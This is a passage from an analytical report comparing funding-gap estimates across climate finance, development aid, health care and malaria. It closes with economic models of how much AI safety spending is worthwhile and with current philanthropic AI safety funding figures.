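The $840 billion annual shortfall that allAfrica cited implies that developing countries would receive about $460 billion a year, or 35% of the $1.3 trillion goal. If negotiators had set the goal at $1 trillion, the same $460 billion would have left a shortfall of $540 billion.

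At COP31, governments agreed rules for a two-year work programme on climate finance, including what developed countries owe. The text schedules reviews for November 2027 and November 2028 but sets no new sum to be paid, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports that the Centre for Science and Environment, a think tank in Delhi, called the outcome largely procedural.

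Governments also failed to agree on the baseline for tripling adaptation finance by 2035, which they had committed to a year earlier. UNEP estimates that tripling would provide between $85 billion and $120 billion a year. The lower figure is about three times the $28.2 billion provided in 2024, and the higher is three times the $40 billion that governments had set as a goal for 2025. The choice of baseline could therefore change the total by $35 billion a year, more than developed countries provided in 2024.

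### Who prices the needs

A government that hopes for foreign money has a reason to estimate its needs on the high side. About 48% of the costed needs in the climate plans, or $2.4 trillion, are for actions that countries made conditional, typically on international support. Outsiders often can't check the cost estimates, because 83% of them didn't include a description of the method. For about half of those, the UNFCCC committee could infer the approach from details such as project lists and unit costs.

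UNEP's estimates fit this suspicion, since the figure from national plans was 80% above the modelled one in 2023 and 18% above it in 2025. But they don't prove it, because the models have gaps and governments may know about needs that the models leave out.

Requests for money can also depend on how much is available. In the first funding round of the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, which helps countries with climate harm they couldn't avoid, 119 countries asked for $2.8 billion, and the fund had $342 million to give. Applicants knew that this was a first round, and a larger fund might well have attracted larger requests.

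The total can also understate needs. Many governments lack the staff, data and tools to price their needs, and the total excludes any project they haven't priced, however urgent. Some countries have so little local climate data that they rely on regional or global assessments. The committee warns readers not to treat a short list as a sign of a small need.

The committee's regional counts show that the poorest countries priced a relatively large share of the needs they listed. In Africa, 51 of the 53 countries that listed needs priced some of them, and they priced 57% of the items. In Asia, 20 of 38 countries priced some, and they priced 36% of the items. The least developed countries also priced 57% of their items.

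The most likely explanation is that countries seeking outside help have more reason to estimate their costs, and international agencies often help them do it. China and Brazil have far more economists but less to gain from a costed list of requests. If so, staff shortages lower the quality of poor countries' estimates more than they prevent countries from making them.

Better staffing is also one of the needs in the plans. Countries listed 648 needs for training and other capacity-building but priced only 237 of them, at $10.3 billion altogether. That is about 0.2% of the lower total, so meeting those 237 needs would barely change the funding gap. It might still be some of the most valuable spending on the list, because a ministry that can't design and price a project will struggle to get money for it.

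## How funding-gap estimates have worked in development and health

Development agencies calculated funding gaps for poor countries long before anyone calculated them for climate change. They worked out how much investment a country needed to reach a growth target, subtracted the money it already had and sought the rest from donors. Economists have since tested whether aid and growth followed the pattern this calculation assumes.

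### The financing gap in foreign aid

The calculation uses a model that grew out of work by the economists Roy Harrod in 1939 and Evsey Domar in 1946. In this model, a country's output grows in proportion to the share of output it invests. The incremental capital-output ratio, or ICOR, is the number of dollars of investment it takes to raise annual output by one dollar. So:

required investment (% of GDP) = target growth rate × ICOR

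financing gap = required investment − (domestic saving + private finance)

Suppose a country has a GDP of $10 billion, a growth target of 7% and an ICOR of 3. It must invest 21% of GDP, or $2.1 billion. If domestic saving and private finance provide $1.1 billion, the gap is $1 billion, and under the model, that much aid will produce 7% growth. The size of the gap depends heavily on the ICOR, which economists commonly put between 2 and 5. An ICOR of 2 would make the gap $300 million, and 5 would make it $2.4 billion.

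World Bank economists used the same growth target and ICOR for Uganda in 1996, and the Bank told donors that giving less aid could harm the country's growth. *The Ghost of Financing Gap* (Easterly 1999) reports that over 90% of the Bank's country economists were using some version of the model, even though academic economists had largely abandoned it. Easterly worked at the Bank and had helped extend its version. Domar's article was about short recessions in the United States, not poor countries.

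### Easterly's test

The model makes two predictions that Easterly could check. Each extra dollar of aid should raise investment by at least a dollar, and growth should rise in fixed proportion to the previous year's investment.

To test the first prediction, he compared aid and investment, both as shares of GDP, in 88 countries from 1965 to 1995. Only six showed a statistically significant rise in investment of at least a dollar per dollar of aid. Two of those, Hong Kong and China, received almost no aid relative to the size of their economies. The others were Tunisia, Morocco, Malta and Sri Lanka.

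This test is demanding because, even if aid raised investment by exactly a dollar per dollar, chance alone would put the estimate below one in about half the countries. But only six of the 88 countries passed, and in 53 investment tended to be lower when aid was higher.

Easterly tested the second prediction on data from 138 countries between 1950 and 1992. To pass, an economy's growth had to rise significantly and in simple proportion with investment, with an ICOR between 2 and 5. Israel, Liberia, Réunion and Tunisia passed. Tunisia was the only economy to fit both predictions, and Easterly notes that a single success could easily be luck.

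Defenders of the model said that investment was necessary for growth but not sufficient, and Easterly tested this too. With an ICOR of 3.5, a country would need to invest 24.5% of GDP to grow by 7%. Only 9% of the years in which a country grew that fast came after a year with that much investment. Over four-year periods, the share was 11%.

He also calculated how rich each country would have become if the model had been right. Zambia, which invested heavily at first and received a lot of aid, would have been industrialised by the 1990s, but it was still one of the poorest countries in the world. Researchers who later repeated this comparison with newer data couldn't match his results exactly, but still found that Zambia's income in 2001 was only about a fifth of the prediction.

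### Later evidence on aid

Easterly's results don't show that aid is useless. As he says, a drought can reduce investment and attract aid in the same year, which would make aid look harmful. He tested only short-run effects, and other research has generally found a robust long-run link between investment and growth.

Economists who later reanalysed the three most influential studies of aid and growth, allowing time for aid to take effect, found a more favorable pattern. Investment and growth rose modestly on average after aid increased, though the effect varied greatly between countries and diminished where aid was already high. Aid therefore probably helps growth, but a planner couldn't have predicted how much by dividing aid by an ICOR.

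Filling gaps can also give a government less reason to save, because a larger gap brings more aid. Easterly adds that conditions on aid don't solve this if the government expects donors to relent.

Climate estimates make two similar assumptions, that public money leads to extra investment and that this investment lowers emissions. The second is probably safer than the assumption that investment produces growth, because engineers can predict a wind farm's output much better than economists can predict a country's GDP. The first is less certain, because investors might have built the wind farm without public money.

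### Total need and the next pound in health care

Health planners in Britain also tried to allocate money by need. The Office of Health Economics' *Scarce Resources in Health Care* (1979) describes a common assumption that planners could measure objective needs, work out the best supply of care and share it out fairly. A 1990 law required the local health authorities that bought care for their residents to assess those residents' needs.

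Many health economists define need as capacity to benefit, which is the improvement in health that care could bring about. They don't define it by how many people have a disease and how badly they suffer, because a disease can do great harm even when no treatment helps. In 1993, Anthony Culyer and Adam Wagstaff extended this idea by defining need as the spending required to use up the capacity to benefit.

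Even this definition doesn't show where the next pound would do the most good. In the hypothetical case below, neither condition has received any money yet, and each has a constant cost per healthy year restored.

| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years lost annually | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Healthy years that treatment could restore | 5,000 | 500 |
| Cost per healthy year restored | £50,000 | £5,000 |
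| Spending needed to treat everyone who could benefit | £250 million | £2.5 million |
| Healthy years restored by the next £100,000 | 2 | 20 |

Condition A does more harm, offers more scope for treatment and has a hundred times the estimated need. But the next £100,000 does ten times as much good if the authority spends it on condition B. The authority can use the estimated need later to decide when to switch to condition A, which it should do after spending £2.5 million on condition B.

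Cam Donaldson and Gavin Mooney argued in 1991 that health authorities should set priorities by comparing costs and benefits at the margin instead of measuring total need. Donaldson and Farrar, in *Needs assessment*, applied this kind of economic approach to services for elderly people with dementia. Outside Britain, Devlin and Hansen (2000) objected in *Allocating Vote*, a working paper for the New Zealand Treasury, that needs assessment leaves out how spending at the margin affects health.

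Cohen (1994), in *Marginal analysis in practice*, describes how an authority can do this without extra money. It looks for services it could cut with little loss and moves the money to services where it would achieve more. In the example above, moving £100,000 from condition A to condition B would add 18 healthy years. In a real exercise on maternal and child health, a planning team dropped ten of its 20 initial proposals. The health authority dropped one more and adopted the other nine as policy for 1995. So the method can lead to decisions, although adopting a proposal doesn't prove that it improved anyone's health.

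Needs assessment is still useful because an authority that only compares its existing services may overlook people none of them reach. A survey can find those people, and the authority can then ask what treating them would cost and achieve.

### Malaria's funding gap and the cost of saving a life

Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to UN News (2025). The World Health Organization (WHO) sets a spending target as part of its global malaria strategy. WHO's *World malaria report 2025 partner briefing* (2025) puts spending in 2024 at $3.9 billion, against a target of $9.3 billion for 2025. The gap is therefore $5.4 billion a year, and spending covers 42% of the target.

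A donor can also find an estimate of what a particular malaria programme will achieve. In May 2026, GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for highly cost-effective charities, approved $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to provide bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100.

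The second figure is more useful to a donor, who can compare $4,100 with the cost of saving a life elsewhere. Malaria's funded share would be 42% even if the next $1,000 achieved nothing. That share is higher than the estimates for climate change, so by that measure malaria is less neglected, although it receives about one five-hundredth as much money.

Filling the malaria funding gap would save fewer lives per dollar, on average, than GiveWell's grant, so a donor who assumes the two are equally productive would be misled. At $4,100 per death prevented, $5.4 billion would prevent about 1.3 million deaths a year, more than twice as many as malaria causes directly. GiveWell's estimate also includes deaths to which malaria contributes indirectly, at a rate of 0.57 for each direct death in Congo. Even if that rate held everywhere, malaria would account for only about 960,000 deaths a year.

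Some of the difference comes from geography. In 2020, GiveWell estimated that preventive malaria medicine for children in Chad would cost $8,000 per life saved, and that nets in Guinea would cost $4,500. Nets are unusually cost-effective in Congo because so many children there die of malaria.

The cost per life is uncertain. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, a fixed standard it uses to compare programmes, but the middle half of its estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. At the time, GiveWell was willing to fund programmes that were at least 6 times as cost-effective as the benchmark, so this grant may fall below that threshold.

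### Room for more funding

A charity's room for more funding is the amount it can use before returns fall below a donor's bar. GiveWell's bar of 6 times the benchmark corresponds to about $11,000 per death prevented, assuming other programmes have the same mix of benefits as the Congo grant. A donor with a bar of 16 times the benchmark would run out of opportunities much sooner.

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, makes a similar point in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* (2026). He thinks it makes no sense to call a charity "full", because almost any project could absorb more money. He prefers to say that the foundation's work in Congo is now fully funded at a cost-effectiveness of 16 times the benchmark. If its next project were 12 times the benchmark, it would still be twice as good as GiveWell requires.

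The Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) says that the charity could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years. That is about $670 million to $830 million a year, roughly twice the $347 million it raised in its 2026 financial year, including GiveWell's grant. This amount is 12% to 15% of the global malaria gap. A donor considering nets needs this smaller figure and an estimate of how the cost of saving a life would change as the charity spent the money.

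A donor giving $1,000 only needs to know that the charity still has good uses for the money. The size of the gap matters more to a donor giving $276 million, who could exhaust the best opportunities. GiveWell's grant for nets in Congo shows how such a donor can use a gap estimate. The Global Fund, historically the main funder of net campaigns there, limits the share of its malaria money that any one country can receive. The Against Malaria Foundation expected that, without the grant, 16 of the country's 26 provinces, with 74 million people, would go without nets between 2027 and 2029.

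The foundation used this shortfall to work out how many nets the country needed and what they would cost. The grant includes about $180 million for the nets needed to cover every province and $35 million for distribution in provinces where the Global Fund won't manage it. This is a bottom-up estimate, but a donor can check it more easily than a national total because it lists the places, the product and the other funders.

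The estimated need for malaria nets depends on how often one chooses to replace them. Most countries distribute nets every three years, but GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* reports that nets in Congo last only 18 to 24 months. The grant therefore sets aside about $54 million for second campaigns in five provinces where malaria is common. Replacing nets that often nationwide would raise the estimated need.

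Filling the gap also affects other funders. The grant will buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell thinks it will add only 46 million to the number distributed. GiveWell expects the Global Fund to spend about $115 million on delivering nets, and thinks that without the grant about the same sum would have been split between buying and delivering them. GiveWell's estimate of 67,000 deaths allows for this, but GiveWell also worries that the Global Fund and others may give less in future because GiveWell has become the largest funder. A donor who subtracted current spending from the need would miss both effects.

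### Gap estimates in budgets and appeals

Knowing the full cost of a programme helps people plan it. GiveWell expects its early commitment to let Congo plan campaigns for the whole country at once, instead of revising the plans each time more money arrives. Officials can also use a list of unfunded provinces to see where children will go unprotected, which they can't learn from the cost per life saved.

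The evidence that gap estimates raise money is weaker. Easterly says that the World Bank's figures, along with donors' own judgement, influenced how much aid donors agreed to give. His account is credible because he worked at the Bank, but it doesn't show how much more donors gave because of the figures. The Congo grant is a clearer case, since the foundation's gap estimate helped to set its size, but GiveWell funded it because the cost per life saved was low.

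Global appeals have been less successful. The malaria gap grew from $2.6 billion in 2019 to $5.4 billion in 2024, a WHO official said in Premium Times' *WHO, Africa CDC warn of widening malaria funding gap in Africa* (2026). WHO reports that malaria funding has been roughly level for a decade, so the gap widened mainly because the target rose. Publicising the gap didn't raise enough money to keep up with the target.

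allAfrica's *African Leaders Demand Sustainable Malaria Financing* reports that the Global Fund's latest fundraising round also fell well short of its $18 billion target. Special malaria councils and funds in 12 African countries have raised over $200 million, which is useful but equals about 4% of one year's gap. These results don't prove that appeals based on need fail. Aid for health in Africa fell by 70% in four years, according to Botswana's president, Duma Boko, and malaria programmes might have lost more money if nobody had publicised the shortfall.

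The African Union report Boko was presenting also projects that a 30% funding cut could mean 640 million fewer nets and 397,000 more deaths by 2030. A finance minister can weigh those deaths against the savings, which is much closer to marginal analysis than comparing current spending with a target.

Coefficient Giving, which provided $212 million of the Congo grant, raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, the largest recent increase in money for programmes like these. It attributed the rise mostly to having come to expect more future giving from its own funders, so a new estimate of need had little to do with it.

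## Economic models of how much AI safety spending is worthwhile

GiveWell could price its grant for Congo because it knew what the money would buy. Economists who study AI risk usually start instead with the value people place on their own lives, then ask how much a society should pay to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. This gives a budget worth spending that does not depend on what it would cost to make AI safe.

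The value of life used in these models comes from ordinary safety policy. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, a typical person would give up $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying. Avoiding a 1% chance would be worth $100,000, more than a year's US GDP per person.

### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds a model on this reasoning. A society lives through a dangerous period, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Until then, the society divides its income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. The chance of extinction is δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The society chooses x to maximise:

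u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction people get from consumption now, V is the value of their lives after the danger has passed, and β discounts V because it comes later. At the best level of spending:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is what people lose by consuming a dollar less. The right side is what they gain by spending that dollar on safety, which is the fall in risk, −δ′(x), times the value of surviving. As long as the right side is larger, the society should spend another dollar on safety. If the right side is smaller even for the first dollar, the society should spend nothing.

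Jones rearranges this condition so that the ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:

- the percentage by which risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, which he thinks is plausibly at least 0.01
- the risk itself, for which he takes 1%
- the value of a remaining life divided by a year's consumption, which is about 180, since consumption per American is $56,000

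Multiplying them gives 1.8%. This is only a rough guide, because the first two numbers change as spending rises.

### The baseline result

For a fuller answer, Jones has to assume how risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove. The term αN sets how fast spending removes that share. Jones chooses the value of αN by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on safety, which this report calls effectiveness.

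Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk, of which spending can remove at most half, and a danger that lasts ten years. It also assumes 50% effectiveness, meaning that each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk that is left. Spending one year's GDP would therefore cut the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. Counting only people alive today, Jones finds that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. This would remove two-thirds of the removable risk and leave a total risk of 0.67%.

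The best budget depends a good deal on the inputs. It is 8.3% of GDP if the assumed initial risk is halved and 23.2% if it is doubled. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best budget is 5.9%. It is zero if the initial risk is 0.1%.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times, drawing inputs at random from ranges he chose. The budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. These shares depend on his ranges. For example, he drew effectiveness evenly from 0% to 99%, and nobody has evidence that this is the right distribution.

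Jones supports the large spending estimates by comparing them with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

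### Changing only the effectiveness of spending

The table keeps every other baseline input fixed. The budgets are Jones's, and the last column comes from his risk formula.

| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Best budget, % of GDP per year | Risk left | Risk removed by the first dollar (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.00% | 0.15 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 0.93% | 0.32 |
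| 50% | 15.8 | 0.67% | 1 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 0.57% | 2.3 |

Solving his equation for the break-even point gives an effectiveness of about 15%. As effectiveness rises from 15% to 20%, the best budget rises from nothing to 7.2% of GDP, or about $2.2 trillion a year for the United States. I doubt anyone can estimate effectiveness precisely enough to distinguish 15% from 20%.

The best budget also falls when effectiveness rises from 50% to 80%, because the society gets most of the available safety for less money. Yet the first dollar does 2.3 times as much good at 80%. Measuring neglect by the gap between current spending and the best budget would therefore wrongly rank the 50% case as more neglected.

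### A problem with the baseline

The published baseline fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The equation measures income in ten-year periods but the value of life in years of consumption. If both use years, the best budget in the baseline is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if a year's GDP would remove more than about 81% of the removable risk. The averages from the random runs would fall too.

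A higher risk can still justify a large budget. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With matching units and a 5% risk, the best budget is about 8% of GDP. But his claim that even a 1% risk justifies very large spending holds only if money is much more effective than he assumes.

### Risk reduction per dollar

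The right side of Jones's condition is marginal value, and neglect is supposed to be a proxy for it. Jones has to assume what each dollar will do before he can calculate a budget, so a donor can't use his model to find out whether the next dollar for AI safety is unusually valuable.

In his August 2025 slides, Jones gives the value-of-life argument and then adds, "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" Gan (2026) observes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe.

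The cost of saving a life depends heavily on this number. In Jones's baseline, the first dollars reduce risk at a rate of about 0.35 percentage points for each year's worth of US GDP spent. Counting all eight billion people alive, that is roughly $1.1 million per life saved, compared with $4,100 for GiveWell's bed nets in Congo. A donor who believed the baseline and cared only about people alive today would do better to buy nets. But if the first $1 billion cut the risk from 1% to 0.99%, it would save a life for every $1,250, and AI safety would be the better choice. Neither estimate of risk reduction is based on measurement.

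Jones assumes a life is worth $10 million. The cost of saving a life is a separate quantity that depends on how effective the spending is. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a 2025 forum post about Jones's paper, compared the two, pointing out that GiveWell's charities save lives for about $5,000 each, 2,000 times less than $10 million.

Another commenter objected, more convincingly, that a government suddenly spending $100 billion a year might do more harm than good, because many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making the risk worse. This can't happen in Jones's formula, where more money always lowers the risk.

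The formula's shape also affects how often the best budget is zero. Under this formula, the first dollar removes only a limited amount of risk, and that reduction may be worth less than a dollar. If returns followed a square-root curve, the first few dollars would be extremely productive, so some spending would always be worthwhile, though perhaps very little.

### Whose lives count

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, but questions whether governments value extinction as the sum of individual deaths. She looks at asteroid defence, where one country's spending also protects everyone else. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to lower the chance of a devastating strike on the country by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American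 life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses.

Governments could value lives lost to asteroids highly and still have spent little on the programme, if it was a bargain. But Chevalier guesses that the programme has only halved the risk. If the remaining risk could be removed as cheaply and governments haven't paid for it, they are acting as though lives lost to asteroids were worth less than lives lost on the roads. They may be making a mistake. Either way, her example is better evidence of what governments will pay than of what they should pay.

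She also expects countries to leave the cost to others. If the United States paid for alignment research, other countries would benefit without contributing. If it restrained its own AI companies, some other countries might speed up their AI development. Jones's model has a single decision-maker, so it can't represent either response.

Jones also considers future generations by adding one future population the same size as today's, with each newborn's life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the value of survival and raises his baseline budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Counting trillions of future people would raise the value of survival far more.

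In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley say democratic governments can't base policy on that kind of argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. For AI, their conclusion depends, like Jones's, on how effective the spending would be, which is unknown.

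*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec, 2025) finds that a greater threat of human extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, because people who think humanity may die out have less reason to invest in the future. In Jones's model, by contrast, a greater threat from AI raises the optimal amount of safety spending. The two results are compatible if the added danger is one that spending can't remove. For example, AI safety spending is worth less to people who expect a nuclear war to kill them anyway. Jones accounts for such risks through the discount factor β.

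*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises work such as Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. If the superintelligence's incentives favoured helping, the initial risk would be lower, and so would the amount worth spending on safety.

### Refusing or slowing AI

Jones assumes that AI will arrive regardless of how much society spends. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, instead model a planner who can refuse to build it. The planner weighs 30% annual growth with AI against 1.75% without it, and accepts some chance of immediate extinction in return for faster growth.

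The risk the planner accepts depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption is worth the same as the last, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. In the paper's preferred case, where extra consumption soon adds very little value, the limit is 0.28%. With a slightly stronger version of that assumption, it is about 0.001%. All three figures assume a 3% discount rate.

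They also ask what the planner would pay to avoid the risk if nobody can stop AI. Even in the case most favourable to building it, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. However, 87.5% is the most the planner would pay for certain safety, which no available spending can guarantee. The calculation doesn't account for how effectively spending reduces the risk, so it gives an upper limit on the budget rather than a recommended amount.

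Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a more permissive conclusion by counting the people superintelligence might save. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive today will otherwise die. He finds that, for these people, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, with a brief pause before full deployment.

Slowing down can be one way to make AI safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. In the model, if customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the dangerous period, the chance of catastrophe falls from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%.

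Taking the computing power from capability research instead delays stronger models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Customers lose little from this if the company couldn't quickly switch its research computers to serving them once development ended. If it could, they lose more from each month of delay, and in the baseline, taking the computing power from customers then causes a smaller overall loss. Either way, much of the loss is in service or progress, which a tally of AI safety spending would not include.

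Competition makes the effect of money harder to predict. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split their resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk depending on the size of the market. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms may keep racing even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development can. Paying for faster safety research may therefore not be enough to end a race.

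### Worthwhile spending and required spending

In Jones's baseline, spending can remove only half of the risk. Removing 99% of that half would cost about 6.6 years of GDP, more than four times his optimal budget. In this case, the amount worth spending is far less than it would take to come close to solving the problem.

The amount worth spending to remove a risk can be far less than people would pay to remove it. At $100,000 per person, 340 million Americans would pay $34 trillion to remove a 1% risk. If a reliable fix cost $10 billion, the other $33.99 trillion would be better spent on something else.

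Gan's paper on risk ceilings comes closer to estimating required spending because it starts with the target of keeping the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1% while delaying AI by no more than a year. In its scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. If the company devoted all its computing power to this research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Development can take at most 30 months.

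If safety research were half as productive, the same work would take 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. A smaller drop in productivity could still raise costs a lot. The cheapest policy of doing safety research first costs customers 4.1% of the value of five years' service at the productivity Gan assumes, and 13% close to the lowest productivity at which such a policy can work. Gan fitted the productivity to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures show how such an estimate would work but aren't evidence of what safety will cost.

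### The recommended budgets in dollars

In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. He quotes Jones, who says he can't give the exact number but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In his slides, Jones settles on a third of 1%, about $100 billion, as an amount straightforward to justify.

Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, converts Jones's range of 1% to 8% of GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, although 8% of the same GDP would be about $2.3 trillion. The title claims a shortfall of more than three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000), which implies current spending of less than $290 million a year when measured from the low end of the range. The table uses $290 million for comparison, though the true figure could be much higher if companies'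 internal work is counted.

| Budget for the United States | Dollars per year | Multiple of $290 million |
|---|---|---|
| One third of 1% of GDP | $100 billion | 340 |
| 1% of GDP | $310 billion | 1,070 |
| 8.1% of GDP, the average of Jones's runs | $2.5 trillion | 8,700 |
| 15.8% of GDP, his baseline | $4.9 trillion | 16,900 |

The average of Jones's runs is more than the world now spends on climate change. $290 million is about 0.1% of the $310 billion budget, while climate mitigation is 24% to 31% funded. But the climate percentages are based on the cost of reaching a temperature goal, whereas Jones's budget is an amount he considers worth spending if his guess about effectiveness is right. For a fair comparison, the climate budget would also have to come from a cost-benefit model.

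## Budget shares, costed plans and expert judgement on AI safety

The $290 million a year used above for current AI safety spending is out of date. Thirteen philanthropic funders gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, according to figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list that the online grantmaking platform Manifund updates regularly.

That growth makes AI safety less neglected when measured by absolute spending. The funded share is still unknown, because there is no accepted estimate of the need. Instead, prominent researchers have proposed that safety should get a fixed share of AI budgets, and experts have answered surveys about whether it deserves more.

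### Philanthropic and government money

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
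| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1.85 billion** |

Some of the 2026 figures are uncertain. Manifund estimated the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million from a June statement that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but the foundation still hadn't published a list of them by November. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for everything it funds, including animal welfare. Some money is also counted twice because funders give to one another, though Manifund doubts that this changes the overall picture much.

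More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

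A commitment can cover several years of work. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If both spend evenly, they will use only about $58 million of that $138 million in the first year. The field will therefore probably spend less than $1.85 billion in 2026, and some of the money will fund work in 2027 and 2028.

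Government spending is harder to add up. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field on the forum LessWrong, claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, when public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere began to fund safety research. Philanthropy has more than tripled since then, so governments may have fallen behind again. If they still matched philanthropy in 2025, the two together came to at least $1.1 billion. The same history counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. Those investors expect a return, so their money is more like commercial climate finance than a grant.

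### Counting companies' internal work

AI companies also pay for safety work, mostly in-house, but their gifts to outsiders are easier to see. Nvidia, the chipmaker, has promised computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

No comparable total exists for internal work. Gan assumes that an AI company puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, 50% into making models more capable and 45% into serving customers, but the 5% is a model input, not a measurement. The table shows how much such a share could matter. It uses an assumed total of $50 billion a year in computing spending by the leading companies, a round number chosen for the arithmetic, and adds the safety share of that spending to the philanthropic total. The last column applies the 80,000 Hours scale for neglectedness.

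| Share of company computing that goes to safety | Internal spending | Total with philanthropy | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | – | $1.85 billion | 3.5 |
| 1% | $0.5 billion | $2.35 billion | 3.3 |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $4.35 billion | 2.7 |
| 10% | $5 billion | $6.85 billion | 2.3 |

Counting companies' internal work could more than triple the AI safety total, but that would lower the score by only about one point, and climate finance would still be almost 300 times as large. The missing company figures therefore hardly affect a comparison with climate by absolute spending, though they matter a great deal for estimating what fraction of a safety budget the world has already funded.

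The total also depends on what people call safety. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) limits the term to research aimed mainly at reducing risks, beyond the reduction that comes from making systems more capable. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey, described safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably is safety work by the earlier description, but probably only product improvement by AI Impacts' definition.

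### A third of AI research budgets

The best-known budget proposal is that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made it in 2023 in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in 2024.

The proposal would require at least $3.3 billion in safety spending for every $10 billion spent on AI research. A company with a research budget of $5.6 billion would have to spend as much on safety as all thirteen philanthropic funders combined expect to give in 2026. This would be a very large increase if companies now spend a few percent of their research budgets on safety, but a modest one if they already spend a quarter. Without audited figures, people outside the companies can't tell which is closer to the truth.

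Who gives up the money makes a big difference. Take Gan's assumed split of computing power, in which safety gets 5% and capability research gets 50%, so that safety has about 9% of the research total. There are two simple ways to raise that to a third:

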